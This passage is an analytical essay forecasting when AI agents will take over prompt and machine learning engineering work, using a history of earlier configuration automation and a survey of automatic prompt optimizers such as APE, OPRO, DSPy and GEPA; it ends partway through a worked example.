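# Forecasting how quickly AI will take over the work of prompt engineers and machine learning engineers

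## The tasks, and what it means for AI to take them over

Prompt engineers and machine learning engineers do what is called configuration work. They choose the wording, data, settings and code that make a general AI system do a particular job, such as answering a bank's customers or spotting fraudulent payments, and they test whether it does that job well. AI systems now do a growing part of this work, and forecasters disagree about how soon people will be able to state only the result they want and rely on what the AI produces. They disagree partly about the technology and partly because they are forecasting different things under the same name.

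### What the engineers work on

A language model is a program that computes which words probably come next in a text, and it builds an answer by repeating that step. To train one, developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, run vast amounts of text through it and shift the weights little by little to improve its predictions. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. Engineers also choose settings called hyperparameters, which training does not adjust, such as how far the weights move at each step or how many times the model goes through the data. A bad choice can waste an expensive training run.

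A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives to a finished model. *Prompt Engineer* (Vu and Oppenlaender, 2025) describes prompts as programs that steer a model without changing its weights. This distinction separates the two jobs fairly well, since prompt engineers work on the input, while machine learning engineers train or retrain models, put them into service and keep them running.

An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop. The model writes a command, a program runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the cycle repeats until the model marks the task as done. Prompt engineers work in the same kind of loop when they rewrite and retest a prompt, as do machine learning engineers when they adjust a training run, which is why both jobs are so exposed to automation by agents.

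### Two working weeks

Prompt engineers spend much of the week repeating a short cycle. When the product gives a wrong or clumsy answer, they collect similar cases, rewrite the instructions or add worked examples, run the new version on a set of test questions and compare the scores. Between these steps, they talk with people who know what a right answer would look like.

Job ads fit this picture, though they are limited evidence. Vu and Oppenlaender collected LinkedIn ads on a single day in April 2025 and found only 72 for prompt engineers among about 20,660 for data and AI jobs. The 72 ads asked for prompting techniques and Python, the field's usual programming language. Teamwork and communication made up 43.8% of the soft skills in these ads, compared with about 39% in ads for the other jobs. Britain's AI Safety Institute advertised a more technical role in July 2024, offering £65,000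 to £135,000 for a senior prompt engineer to draw out the full abilities of advanced models and improve the software around agents.

A machine learning engineer's work has more parts than a prompt engineer's. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, interviewed 18 engineers responsible for models in live use, in fields from chatbots to finance, and found a common workflow. The engineers select, label and check data. They run experiments, and prefer improving the data to inventing new model designs. They release a new version to a growing share of users, reviewing the results with product managers and domain experts at each stage. Then they monitor it and take turns being on call in case it breaks.

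The researchers had expected the later stages to be easy to automate, but found teams doing them manually. One likely reason is a principle that engineers at Google named "Changing Anything Changes Everything." Altering a single default value from 0 to −1 can shift the behavior of a whole system, so someone has to monitor it.

Training models, the step outsiders associate with the job, takes up little of the time. Respondents to *Data Science*, a 2022 survey by the programming-tool maker JetBrains, spent most of their time preparing and exploring data. In the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *State of Production ML* (2025), 42% of practitioners named monitoring as a challenge, 37% named access to training data, and 34% named data pipelines, the programs that collect and clean data on a schedule.

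All of this predates the wide use of agents, but the duties have lasted. *Beyond Job Titles* (Cao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 36,081 early-career ads collected up to October 2026. The ads for machine learning engineers still describe putting models into working applications, building data pipelines and checking how models behave in use. Nearly all the ads were for internships, so they show what employers want from beginners but little about senior staff.

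### A list of tasks

Tracking automation task by task requires a list of tasks. Economists usually use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 US occupations and the tasks in each, but it is too coarse for AI work. For example, the first task it lists for computer and information research scientists is to analyze problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything they do.

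The research group Epoch AI has therefore proposed a narrower list in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). The list divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyze, communicate) and more than sixty tasks. The run phase, for example, splits into monitoring runs, looking after the hardware and keeping finished models available to users. Epoch AI divided a task further whenever its parts might plausibly be automated at very different times, which makes the list unusually useful for forecasting. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) already uses it to sort the work that the company's researchers give to agents.

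Most machine learning engineers work outside such companies, on smaller systems. Their tasks, and those of prompt engineers, fit the six phases without much forcing:

| Phase | Prompt engineer | Machine learning engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Picks which bad answers to fix first | Picks the next experiment; judges whether a new model merits release |
| Design | Plans the prompt's structure and the test of a good answer | Chooses input features, type of model and measure of success |
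| Build | Writes prompts, examples and the code that links the model to documents | Selects and labels data; writes pipelines and training code |
| Run | Runs prompt versions over test cases | Launches and monitors training, releases in stages, answers alerts |
| Analyze | Reads wrong answers and looks for a pattern | Compares versions; traces a fall in accuracy to its cause |
| Communicate | Finds out from colleagues what users need | Agrees on measures with product managers; reports results |

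The tasks in these rows take very different amounts of time. The eight researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI Researchers on Automation of AI R&D* said that forming hypotheses is quick and implementation is slow. If that holds for engineers too, agents that write and run code will take over most of the hours of work well before they take over the decisions, which need little time but determine what the other work is for. A forecast of hours saved could then differ by years from a forecast of decisions handed over, and both could be right.

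### Telling a system how, or only what

A method-level specification gives the steps or settings a system should use. An outcome-level specification gives only the desired result and leaves the method to the system. Real requests fall anywhere between the two.

A firm that receives thousands of complaints a week might want a classifier, a program that labels each one as billing, delivery, faulty product or safety hazard. At the most detailed level of instruction, an engineer specifies the model, the prompt, twelve sample complaints and their order, and tells the model to return only one label. The engineer also sets the temperature, which governs how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. If the firm prefers to train its own small classifier, the engineer sets each hyperparameter instead. In both cases the engineer makes every choice, so the quality of the result depends on those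 choices.

The engineer can also describe a procedure. For example, the engineer might ask an agent to set aside 2,000 labelled complaints from last year, then use the rest to draft and score ten prompts and train a small classifier. The agent would keep whichever prompt or classifier makes the fewest errors and test it once on the 2,000. The agent now picks the wording and the settings, but the request is still method-level because the engineer has chosen the kind of search and the measure of success.

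The firm may instead specify only the result, requiring that at most 2 in 100 complaints go to the wrong team and that at most 1 in 1,000 safety hazards be missed. An agent given this task has to find the data, choose a method, and notice problems such as two teams disagreeing about what counts as a delivery complaint. It also has to show that it has met both limits.

Showing that the classifier meets its error limits takes more work than the short request suggests. If its true error rate is *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* randomly drawn complaints is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Getting that chance below 5% takes about 150 complaints when *e* is 2% and about 3,000 when *e* is 0.1%. For the safety limit, all 3,000 must be correctly labelled safety hazards, and few firms have that many. So with a request at the outcome level, the engineer no longer chooses the prompt but has to define what counts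 as an error and collect the evidence.

### Five thresholds

When somebody predicts that AI will "do" a task like this one, the prediction may concern any of five events.

1. **AI assists.** The engineer asks a model for draft prompts, keeps the good ones and stays in charge throughout.
2. **AI completes the task unaided at a stated rate.** Given the request, an agent delivers a classifier within the error limits in, for example, 8 attempts out of 10, and nobody steps in.
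3. **AI is cheaper than a person at equal quality, checking included.** The agent's fees, the checks and the repair of failures together cost less than the engineer would.
4. **AI is the default in practice.** Most firms that need such a classifier hand the work to an agent as a matter of course.
5. **The work needs no skilled person to oversee it.** A firm could do without anyone able to judge the classifier, and its results would stay good.

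Threshold 2 is only meaningful with a specified success rate. In the November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. Only monitoring has passed the threshold if the required rate is 75%, but launching has passed too if it is 30%. One engineer may do all three kinds of task in the same week.

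Threshold 3 depends on checking at least as much as on skill. Say an engineer would charge $200 for a task, an agent's attempt costs $10, checking it costs $90, and the engineer redoes whatever fails. The firm pays $100 every time and another $200 after each failure, so it saves money only if the agent succeeds more than half the time. That 50% is the task's break-even reliability. Bring the check down to $30 and the figure drops to 20%, with no improvement in the agent at all. (The sum assumes that the check catches every error, which is generous.)

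Passing threshold 2 on a test may have little visible effect on threshold 4. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) reported in February that models had reached parity with industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from across the US economy, while AI's effects on the economy remained muted. There is an older example in machine learning. Software that automatically searches for good hyperparameters had existed for about a decade when Shankar and colleagues published their interviews with engineers, who still had reservations about such tools. The engineers felt that the space of possible experiments was too large to search blindly and that choosing the next one took judgment. The software had automated the tuning but not this choice, and a forecaster could easily have counted the two as one task.

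For threshold 5, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) usefully defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. An organization may skip oversight because of cost or negligence, according to the paper. A firm whose staff have stopped checking for these reasons has not passed threshold 5, although from outside it looks the same as one that has. Heavy use of agents can also make the threshold harder to judge, since people who no longer work on the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot its errors.

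So the five thresholds need not be reached in order, since enthusiasm or fashion can make AI the default before it is cheaper. Epoch AI's ratings, which run from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement), describe how much of a task AI does and who directs it. They don't include a success rate or a cost, and Epoch AI calls them subjective. They correspond loosely to thresholds 1 and 2 and cannot show whether threshold 3 has been met.

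### Tasks, titles and occupations

A forecast for a task is also not a forecast for a job. In the February article, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand three pieces of regular work to AI agents, then guessed when an agent would do each one well enough to use. The researcher gave even odds that an agent could rebuild a complex interactive website, which takes a person several days, by late 2027. Moving a finished article from a document onto two websites, a tedious job of about two hours, reached even odds only by mid-2028. For writing the article, with two rounds of comments allowed, the guess was late 2028 or early 2029. These dates are one person's guesses, but the task that takes a person the least time was not the one the researcher expected AI to do first.

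The researcher also did not expect to lose their job in 2029. People move to whatever AI still does badly, and nobody can fully list those things in advance. For example, once AI writes better podcast questions than the staff do, the hard part becomes following up on a guest's answer in the moment. The researcher guessed that people would keep shifting like this for a handful of years after agents could do large chunks of the work.

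Job titles are an even poorer guide. Employers invent and drop them for their own reasons, and one title can cover several kinds of work. Vu and Oppenlaender cite a study of Dutch ads for "AI engineers" that found three different profiles. In their own data, prompt engineering came up 285 times as a required skill in ads for data analysts, data scientists, data engineers and machine learning engineers, about four times the number of ads for prompt engineers. Counting job titles in April 2025 would therefore have suggested that hardly any employers wanted the skill.

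The tasks of an occupation, meaning everyone who does broadly similar work whatever their job title, change over time. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) describes a small example, a ten-day pilot project on writing and evaluating multiple-choice questions. AI agents took over writing the questions and produced all of the content, but the project still took about 80 hours of a researcher's time. Configuration work took up 52.5% of those hours, which went into building and running the pipeline that fed the agents, including scripts for reading scanned text, merging files, splitting documents and retrieving passages. This was a single project, and its time records were approximate.

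## How long earlier kinds of configuration work took to automate

People have automated configuration work several times since the 1950s. The dates of those cases give forecasters a base rate, meaning how often or how fast something happened in comparable past cases. Three dates matter for each case: when the first automatic system worked at all, when one matched specialists (parity), and when most people with the task used one by default (routine use). The gaps between these dates vary widely, and the average depends heavily on whether it includes tools that never caught on.

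### From machine code to FORTRAN

Before 1954 nearly all programmers wrote in machine code, the instructions of one particular computer, or in assembly language, a shorthand for it. "Automatic programming" systems existed, but they slowed the machine by a factor of five or ten, according to *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (Backus, 1981). John Backus led the IBM team that built the FORTRAN compiler, a program that translates formulas into machine code. Most programmers of the time had concluded that nobody could automate efficient programming. Enthusiasts had also promised them systems with almost human understanding that turned out to be clumsy clerical aids.

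J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler at MIT wrote the first compiler for algebraic formulas. It was running by May 1953, according to *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus's 1978 talk, and it made programs run about ten times slower. IBM's customers would not accept that slowdown, but they wanted cheaper programming because the programmers at a computer center cost at least as much as the computer, and finding errors took a quarter to a half of the machine's time.

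So Backus's team spent most of its effort on speed. When a program reads through a table stored column by column, it can find the entry in row I and column J by multiplying J by the length of a column and adding I. Because the entries lie at regular distances, a good programmer would instead add a constant to the last address. Robert Nelson and Irving Ziller wrote the part of the compiler that analyzed loops and did the same. It produced code for an imaginary machine with unlimited index registers, the fast storage used for addresses. Another part simulated the program to estimate how often each stretch would run, and a third fitted the code into the computer's three index registers. The resulting code sometimes looked so odd that the team suspected a mistake, but they studied it and found it correct.

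Backus judged that no other compiler handled loops as well as FORTRAN's until the middle or late 1960s. He was not neutral, but customers had hand-written programs to compare with, and they adopted FORTRAN quickly. IBM released it for the IBM 704 computer in April 1957. Backus surveyed the sites that had a 704 and reported the replies that September in *Present Status of FORTRAN* (1957). Of 35 sites, nine lacked the magnetic drums that FORTRAN needed, and three had unusual problems. Among the other 23, 35% already used it for at least half of their programs. By April 1958, more than half of 26 surveyed sites used it for more than half of their problems.

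In late 1954 the FORTRAN team told customers that the compiler would take about six months, and they kept giving that estimate until they finished more than two years later. Backus's *Automatic Programming* (1958) puts the work at about 18 person-years. In September 1957 Backus predicted that within six months customers would use FORTRAN for more than half of the scientific problems they ran on the 704, which was roughly right. His adoption forecast was much more accurate than the development forecast, but he made it with a finished compiler and survey replies in hand.

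Programmers still had work after FORTRAN arrived. George Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at General Motors Research, said in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of 5 to 10. The total cost of a typical program, including machine time, fell by a factor of 2.5. These comparisons became less meaningful as programs grew larger and more complex. The company's engineers also took classes in writing their own programs, which reduced the load on its 15 to 20 full-time programmers.

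Hand coding lasted longest for the largest jobs. Backus's 1957 survey found that sites still wrote their few very large jobs, such as nuclear reactor calculations, by hand, and those jobs used most of the machine time. The automated share of programs was therefore much larger than the automated share of computing hours. The next version, FORTRAN II, let programmers write awkward parts of a job in symbolic machine code, as Backus and Heising (1964) described in *FORTRAN*.

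FORTRAN also remained a method-level specification, because programmers still spelled out every step of the calculation even though they no longer chose registers. Backus came to dislike this, writing that such languages kept programmers focused on the details of addresses when they should attend to "the form and content of the overall result".

### Database queries and online searches

Database queries moved further toward describing the result instead of the steps. In older systems, a programmer who wanted every customer in Ohio with an unpaid bill had to write out a route from record to record. In SQL, the language IBM developed for its research database System R, a user describes the rows they want, and software called an optimizer picks the route. Patricia Selinger and colleagues explained how the optimizer does this in *Access Path Selection* (1979).

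The optimizer looks up the query's tables and columns in the system's catalogs, then estimates a cost for each plan it considers. The cost is the number of pages to fetch from disk plus a weight times the number of calls to the storage software. The hardest choice is the order in which to join the tables, since ten tables can be joined in 10!, or about 3.6 million, orders. Selinger's team avoided trying them all by having the optimizer find the lowest-cost way to join each pair of tables, use those results to find the lowest-cost way to join each group of three, and so on. Ten tables form only about 1,000 groups. In the team's tests, the predicted costs were often wrong in absolute terms, but the optimizer still picked the plan with the lowest actual cost in a large majority of cases.

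IBM had a first single-user prototype of System R running by about 1975. Company veterans recounted the long path from prototype to product at the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007). IBM began selling SQL products in 1981, and a US standard for the language followed in 1986, a reasonable date for when its use in new systems became routine. Database specialists then turned to choosing indexes, keeping the optimizer's statistics current and rewriting slow queries. They still do some of this, partly because optimizers misjudge how many rows a step will return. Viktor Leis and colleagues tested several optimizers in *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015) and found large errors in the row estimates of all of them.

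In professional online searching, by contrast, amateurs took over before anyone had shown that they could do it well. From 1971, trained librarians and physicians could search MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's index of journal articles, according to *From Internet to Artificial Intelligence (Al) Bots*. They chose subject terms, combined them in a command language and watched the time, since searches cost money. By 1981 these searchers ran about two million MEDLINE searches a year. In 1983 two search companies began selling simplified evening and weekend services to ordinary users. Grateful Med, a simpler program for health professionals, followed in 1986, and the free website PubMed came later.

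In 1997, large North American research libraries were partway through the shift from searches by librarians to searches by users. Tenopir and Ennis (1998) reported in *The Digital Reference World of Academic Librarians* that 87% of the 68 libraries that replied to a survey that year still offered searches by a librarian. Most of those services had declined sharply, and one that had once been busy was down to 30 searches a year. Price was a major reason. More than half of the libraries had charged users for doing their own online searches in 1991, and none did in 1997.

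There is no date at which users matched the librarians at searching. *Evaluating the impact of MEDLINE filters on evidence retrieval* notes that health professionals in laboratory settings needed about half an hour per topic to find, read and appraise articles, while physicians in practice had two minutes or less. People accepted worse searches because they were free and immediate. They also ran far more of them, over 1.3 billion in MEDLINE and PubMed in 2009, most of which no librarian would ever have run. Librarians began training users, and some kept doing the difficult searches. *Developing a code of practice for literature searching in health sciences*, a paper on guidance for searches done on a client's behalf, reports that most existing guidance concerned systematic reviews, which try to find all the research on a question.

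### Features and settings in machine learning

Until about 2012, computer vision specialists designed features by hand. They wrote programs that turned a photograph into measurements, such as the directions of edges in each small patch, and gave those to a fairly simple classifier. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had trained a network to learn its own features for reading handwritten postal codes, but hand-designed features continued to work better on ordinary photographs. Then in the 2012 ImageNet contest, where programs had five guesses at what each photograph showed, a network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton had an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the best entry from any other team. By 2014 nearly every entrant used such networks.

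Parity took 23 years here, and routine use, at least in the contest, took another two. The network of 2012 was larger than that of 1989 but similar in kind. The biggest change was in the supply of labelled photographs and fast chips, which suggests that a long delay is poor evidence that an approach will never work. The specialists moved on to another kind of configuration work, choosing the number and type of a network's layers and how to connect them.

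So was choosing hyperparameters. Engineers did it by feel or tried every combination on a grid. James Bergstra and Yoshua Bengio showed in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012) why a grid is wasteful. Say there are two settings and only the size of the training step matters. Nine runs on a three-by-three grid test three step sizes, while nine random runs test nine. Random search also comes with a simple guarantee. The chance that at least one of *n* random trials lands in the best 5% of all combinations is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95% at about 60 trials, however many settings there are. (The best 5% may still not be very good.)

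Random search learns nothing from one trial to the next. Bayesian optimization does, as follows:

1. Train the model with a few different settings and record the error of each.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For any untried setting, it gives a predicted error and a margin of uncertainty.
3. Calculate how much each untried setting would be expected to improve on the best error so far, counting a worse result as zero improvement.
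4. Train with the setting that has the highest expected improvement, add the result and go back to step 2.

If the best error so far is 10%, one candidate might have a predicted error of 9.8% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and another 10.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The expected improvement is about 0.2 points for the first and nearly 0.6 for the second, so the method tries the second, which has a higher predicted error but could turn out to be far better. Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams used this approach in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2012) to reach about 15% error on a standard set of small images, against 18% for settings chosen by an expert.

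Google engineers wrote in 2017 that their internal tuning service, Vizier, had become the company's default. But when Xavier Bouthillier and Gaël Varoquaux surveyed authors at two leading machine learning conferences in 2020, most of those who tuned settings still did it by hand or with grid search. The engineers whom Shankar and colleagues interviewed were also wary of automatic tuning, so 2017 is an early date for calling it routine.

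### Tools that stalled

The oldest and most ambitious of the stalled cases is the effort to let people create software without programmers. In 1975 the newsletter EDP Analyzer reported on languages higher-level than COBOL, the standard business language, some of them meant to let non-programmers write procedures for a computer. The idea got its slogan in the early 1980s from the title of James Martin's book *Application Development Without Programmers*. With that decade's products, often called fourth-generation languages, a user described a report or a data-entry form and the software generated the program. This worked well for reports and forms, but most business software is full of exceptions. Someone still had to think of them all and state them exactly, which is much of what programmers do, and the number of programmers kept growing.

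Self-tuning databases had a narrower aim. A database has dozens of settings, such as how much memory to reserve for recent data, and choosing them well takes experienced administrators, according to Andy Pavlo's abstract for his talk *OtterTune*. His group at Carnegie Mellon University built OtterTune, software that monitors a database's workload, trains models on the measurements and recommends settings. In 2017 the group found its recommendations as good as or better than an expert's. Van Aken, Yang and colleagues' *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services* reports a later test on an Oracle database with a recorded real workload, in which OtterTune improved performance by 45% over the settings in use.

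The founders started a company in 2020, according to *Database Optimization on Autopilot*, by their investor Intel Capital. Once customers ran the product on live systems, the founders had to add a good deal of manual work to the automatic process, according to *Towards A Completely Self-Driven Dbms*, a blog post about their talks. In January 2025 Pavlo wrote in *Databases in 2024* that the company was dead. Companies close for many reasons, so the closure is little evidence about the algorithms, but it does show that beating an expert in a published test was not enough to keep the company in business.

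Automated machine learning, or AutoML, searches over learning methods and their settings at the same time. Auto-WEKA, an academic program, did this in 2013, and Google began selling an AutoML service in 2018. In 2020 Amazon researchers reported that their AutoGluon software beat 99% of participants in two data science contests after four hours of training. Those contests supplied a prepared table, a defined target and a scoring rule, so they did not test the data work that takes up much of an engineer's time. If choosing and tuning models takes, say, 20% of the time on a project, a perfect AutoML tool saves at most that 20%, and someone still has to prepare the data before the tool can start.

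Neural architecture search was an attempt to automate the design work that the vision specialists had moved on to. In the version that Barret Zoph and Quoc Le presented in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a network called the controller generates descriptions of other networks, layer by layer. The software trains each described network and measures its accuracy on images held back from training. That accuracy serves as a reward, which makes the controller more likely to generate similar descriptions. Zoph and Le repeated this for 12,800 networks, using 800 training chips (GPUs) at a time. The search took 28 days, equal to about 61 years on a single chip, and the best network roughly equalled the best hand-designed ones on small images. A 2017 version that used less computation beat the best hand-designed networks on ImageNet.

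In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar picked networks at random from the same set of possible designs that automated search methods used. They either dropped poor candidates early or trained many at once with shared weights. The random picks did about as well as a leading search method, so much of the skill must have gone into defining the set. People had done that by hand, filling it with parts they already knew to be good.

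By 2018 other researchers had cut the cost about a thousandfold, so it was only a temporary obstacle. But the gains over a good manual design were small, and developers got more out of larger models and more data. The builders of large language models mostly kept the transformer, which people had designed by hand in 2017, and adjusted it themselves.

### The base rate, with and without the failures

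| Work | First working system | Parity | Routine | Years to routine | What the specialists did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine code | 1953 | 1957 | 1958 | 5 | Wrote larger programs; hand-coded the hardest parts |
| Query planning | 1975 | 1979 | 1986 | 11 | Chose indexes, fixed slow queries |
| Online searching | 1983 | No clear date | 1997 | 14 | Trained users, searched for systematic reviews |
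| Hand-built image features | 1989 | 2012 | 2014 | 25 | Designed networks |
| Hyperparameter tuning | 2011 | 2012 | 2017 | 6 | Worked on data and choice of experiments |
| General business programming | 1975 | Not by 2024 | Not by 2024 | More than 49 | Kept programming |
| Database settings | 2017 | 2017 | Not by 2024 | More than 7 | Kept tuning, with vendors' tools |
| AutoML | 2013 | 2020 | Not by 2024 | More than 11 | Kept building models, sometimes with AutoML for a first version |
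| Network design | 2016 | 2017 | Not by 2024 | More than 8 | Kept designing, mostly around the transformer |

Several of these dates are judgment calls, and another historian could place some of them years earlier or later. For example, database vendors had tuning aids long before 2017, and the 1953 date for machine code excludes cruder systems from 1952.

The five cases that became routine took 5, 6, 11, 14 and 25 years, a median of 11. Anyone who collects famous examples of automation will get a similar figure, since those examples became famous because the automation worked.

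If the four stalled tools count as never becoming routine, the median of the nine cases is the fifth value in order, 25 years. That judges database tuning too early, since it had had only seven years by 2024. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method from medical statistics, counts each unfinished case only for as long as somebody could have seen it finish. One of the nine cases became routine in year 5, so the estimated share not yet routine falls to 8/9. One of the remaining eight followed in year 6, which lowers the share to 8/9 × 7/8, or 78%. Database settings and network design drop out of the count at years 7 and 8, leaving five cases. One of those became routine in year 11, which lowers the share to 62%. In year 14 it was one of three, and the share falls to 41%. The median is therefore 14 years, the point at which the share first drops below half.

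Including the failures changes the estimate more for the later stage, from parity to routine use. The four successes with a known date took 1, 2, 5 and 7 years, a median of 3.5. Three of the stalled tools had also reached parity in at least one published test but were still not in routine use four to seven years later. Including those three by the same method doubles the median to 7 years. A forecaster who expects a profession to hand over its work soon after an AI first beats it on a test is implicitly using the 3.5-year median.

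Nine cases is a small sample, and it includes only those that left good records. Small failed tools mostly leave none, which makes automation look faster than it was. Successes can be overlooked too, since hardly anyone now thinks of assigning registers as something people once did for a living.

### Which past cases are comparable

A base rate depends on its reference class, the past cases chosen as comparable, and forecasters disagree about whether any of these cases belong in it. One objection is that every tool in the table was narrow. FORTRAN did not decide what to calculate, and AutoML could not ask a colleague what a column of data meant. When a tool reached its limit, people had to invent a different one. A general AI model that improves every few months can get better at many of these tasks at once, and it can use the files and programs a firm already has. On this view, the old lags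 mostly reflect how long people took to invent each tool, and agents will not repeat them.

Part of this is clearly right. The time from first working system to parity ran from under a year to 23 years, depending on chips, data and ideas specific to each case, so an average of those figures is of very little use for forecasting agents. The cases are also a poor guide to what work people will move to. Vision specialists moved from designing features to designing networks, and automating network design took a separate research effort. A general system may soon be able to do the work people move to as well. Still, people have claimed generality before. The FORTRAN team wrote in 1954 that their system "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", but the first release had weak facilities for finding errors.

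The opposing view is that organizations cause most of the delay, whatever the tool. Some of the evidence above supports this, because adoption depended on things other than the quality of the software. A quarter of the sites in Backus's first survey could not run FORTRAN because they lacked a piece of hardware. Libraries' customers switched to searching for themselves as the fees disappeared. OtterTune had good algorithms but still needed people to fit it to each customer's systems. If these cases are typical, better models will shorten the delay only a little.

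But organizations are not always slow. FORTRAN went from release to majority use in about a year, in an industry full of skeptics. The quick cases seem to share a large gain that users could check for themselves. Programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer in 1954, and a customer could run the compiled program and time it. AutoML's results were just as easy to check, but it automated a much smaller share of the work. This is a conjecture based on few cases, but it would explain more of the differences in the table than a tool's date or sophistication does.

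The two views are mostly about different stages. A forecaster who accepts the point about generality can ignore how long earlier tools took to reach parity and measure AI progress directly, but still use the record of how long they took to go from parity to routine use. That took between one and seven years when it happened, and there was a substantial chance that it would not happen in that time. Automatic prompt optimizers, which search over wordings much as random search goes through settings, are narrow enough to resemble the earlier cases in every respect. For agents that take on the whole job, the earlier cases are a precedent only for the later stage, and a weaker one if the agents can also fit themselves into the organization.

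## Prompt engineering from 2020 to 2026

Prompt engineering grew into a recognizable skill after 2020 and became a highly paid job title in 2023. By 2025, business magazines were calling the title obsolete. Researchers measured parts of this change as it happened.

"Prompt engineering" can mean a job title, skill at wording prompts, or the work of giving a model the information it needs and testing what it produces. These have fared very differently since 2023, and much of the argument over whether prompt engineering is dead comes from people using the term for different things.

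### Why early models needed careful wording

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was trained only to continue text. A user who typed a question might get back more questions, since questions on web pages often come in lists. To get an answer, people wrote the beginning of a document that the answer would naturally continue. The usual method was few-shot prompting, which puts a few solved examples before the new case. Someone sorting complaints would type three complaints with their labels, then a fourth with the label left blank.

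According to *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), GPT-3's accuracy varied drastically with the phrasing of the prompt and the order of the examples. Some later models were just as sensitive to the prompt. Januschewsky (2026) recounts in *Ist Prompt Engineering wirklich tot?* that Melanie Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout of prompts and found differences of up to 76 percentage points in the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023.

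Some of the largest gains came from asking a model to show its working. If the model writes the answer first, the working can't affect it. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a small Meta model from 2024. Someone has 10 liters of orange drink that is two-thirds water, spills one liter, and mixes the rest with 15 liters of pineapple drink that is three-fifths water. How much water is in the mixture? The model first answered "16 liters", then correctly worked out 6 + 9 = 15, and then went back to 16. A model that its developers had trained on worked solutions did the steps first and answered 15.

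In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google added worked solutions to few-shot examples and called the method chain-of-thought prompting. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then found that adding the sentence "Let's think step by step" had much the same effect without any examples. The sentence raised the accuracy of one version of GPT-3 on MultiArith, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 17.7% to 78.7%.

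No engineer could have worked out beforehand that the sentence would add 61 points. People found such sentences by trial and error, so employers valued those who had experimented the most. The reliance on trial and error also made the skill a good target for automation, because a program can try far more sentences than a person can.

### Searching for prompts automatically

Most prompt optimizers are variations on one procedure:

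1. A person collects examples with right answers and chooses a rule for scoring.
2. A language model writes several candidate prompts.
3. A program runs each candidate on the examples and scores it.
4. The program keeps the best candidates.
5. A language model looks at the scores or the errors, writes revised prompts, and the program returns to step 3 until it has used up its budget.

Automatic prompt optimization is similar to automatic hyperparameter tuning, except that the settings are sentences and a language model proposes the next one to try.

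*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE, an early method for automating prompt writing. APE gives a model sample inputs and outputs, asks it for instructions that would explain them, and keeps the instructions that score best. These matched or beat human annotators' instructions on all 24 tasks in one set and on 17 of 21 in another. Annotators' instructions are probably easier to beat than a prompt that an engineer has spent a week tuning.

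OPRO, which Chengrun Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, relied more on step 5. In each round the model received a list of earlier prompts with their scores and wrote new ones. On grade-school math problems, the best prompt it found for Google's PaLM 2 model was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step", which scored 80.2%, against 71.8% for Kojima's sentence.

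DSPy, a programming framework from Stanford University, automates the wording of prompts. The engineer specifies the input and output of each step in a system, such as a complaint and its label. The software runs the system on examples and adds the runs that ended in a right answer to the prompt as demonstrations. In a 2023 paper, Omar Khattab and colleagues reported that, with GPT-3.5, the resulting systems generally beat standard few-shot prompts by more than 25%. MIPROv2, a later DSPy optimizer, searches over instructions and examples together.

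Most of these methods learn mainly from scores. GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also uses the full record of a failed run, including the model's reasoning and any error messages. A language model reads that record and proposes a rule that would have prevented the failure.

### One round on a small example

Suppose the firm with the complaints uses GEPA to find its prompt. It sets aside eight labelled complaints for choosing between candidates. The starting prompt, A, is "Label this complaint as billing, delivery, faulty product or safety hazard." It gets complaints 1 to 5 right and 6 to 8 wrong. One round of GEPA would then go like this:

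1. The program draws four other labelled complaints and runs prompt A on them. A gets two right. It labels "The kettle's handle melted and burned my hand" as a faulty product and "You charged me for a parcel that never came" as billing.
2. The scoring program returns 2 out of 4, with a comment on each error, such as "Safety hazard, because somebody was hurt."
3. A language model receives prompt A, the answers and the comments, and writes prompt B, which adds two rules. If a product hurt someone, choose safety hazard even if the product is also faulty. If nothing arrived, choose delivery even if the customer mentions a charge.
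4. B gets all four right, so the program tries it on the eight complaints set aside. (If B had done no better than A, the program would have dropped it.) B gets seven. It misses number 5, "I cancelled my order, so nothing came, but you still charged me", which belongs under billing. The new rule about deliveries caused the error.
5. The program chooses which prompt to revise next. A is among the best so far on five complaints and B on seven, so it picks A with a probability of 5/12 and B with a probability of 7/12.

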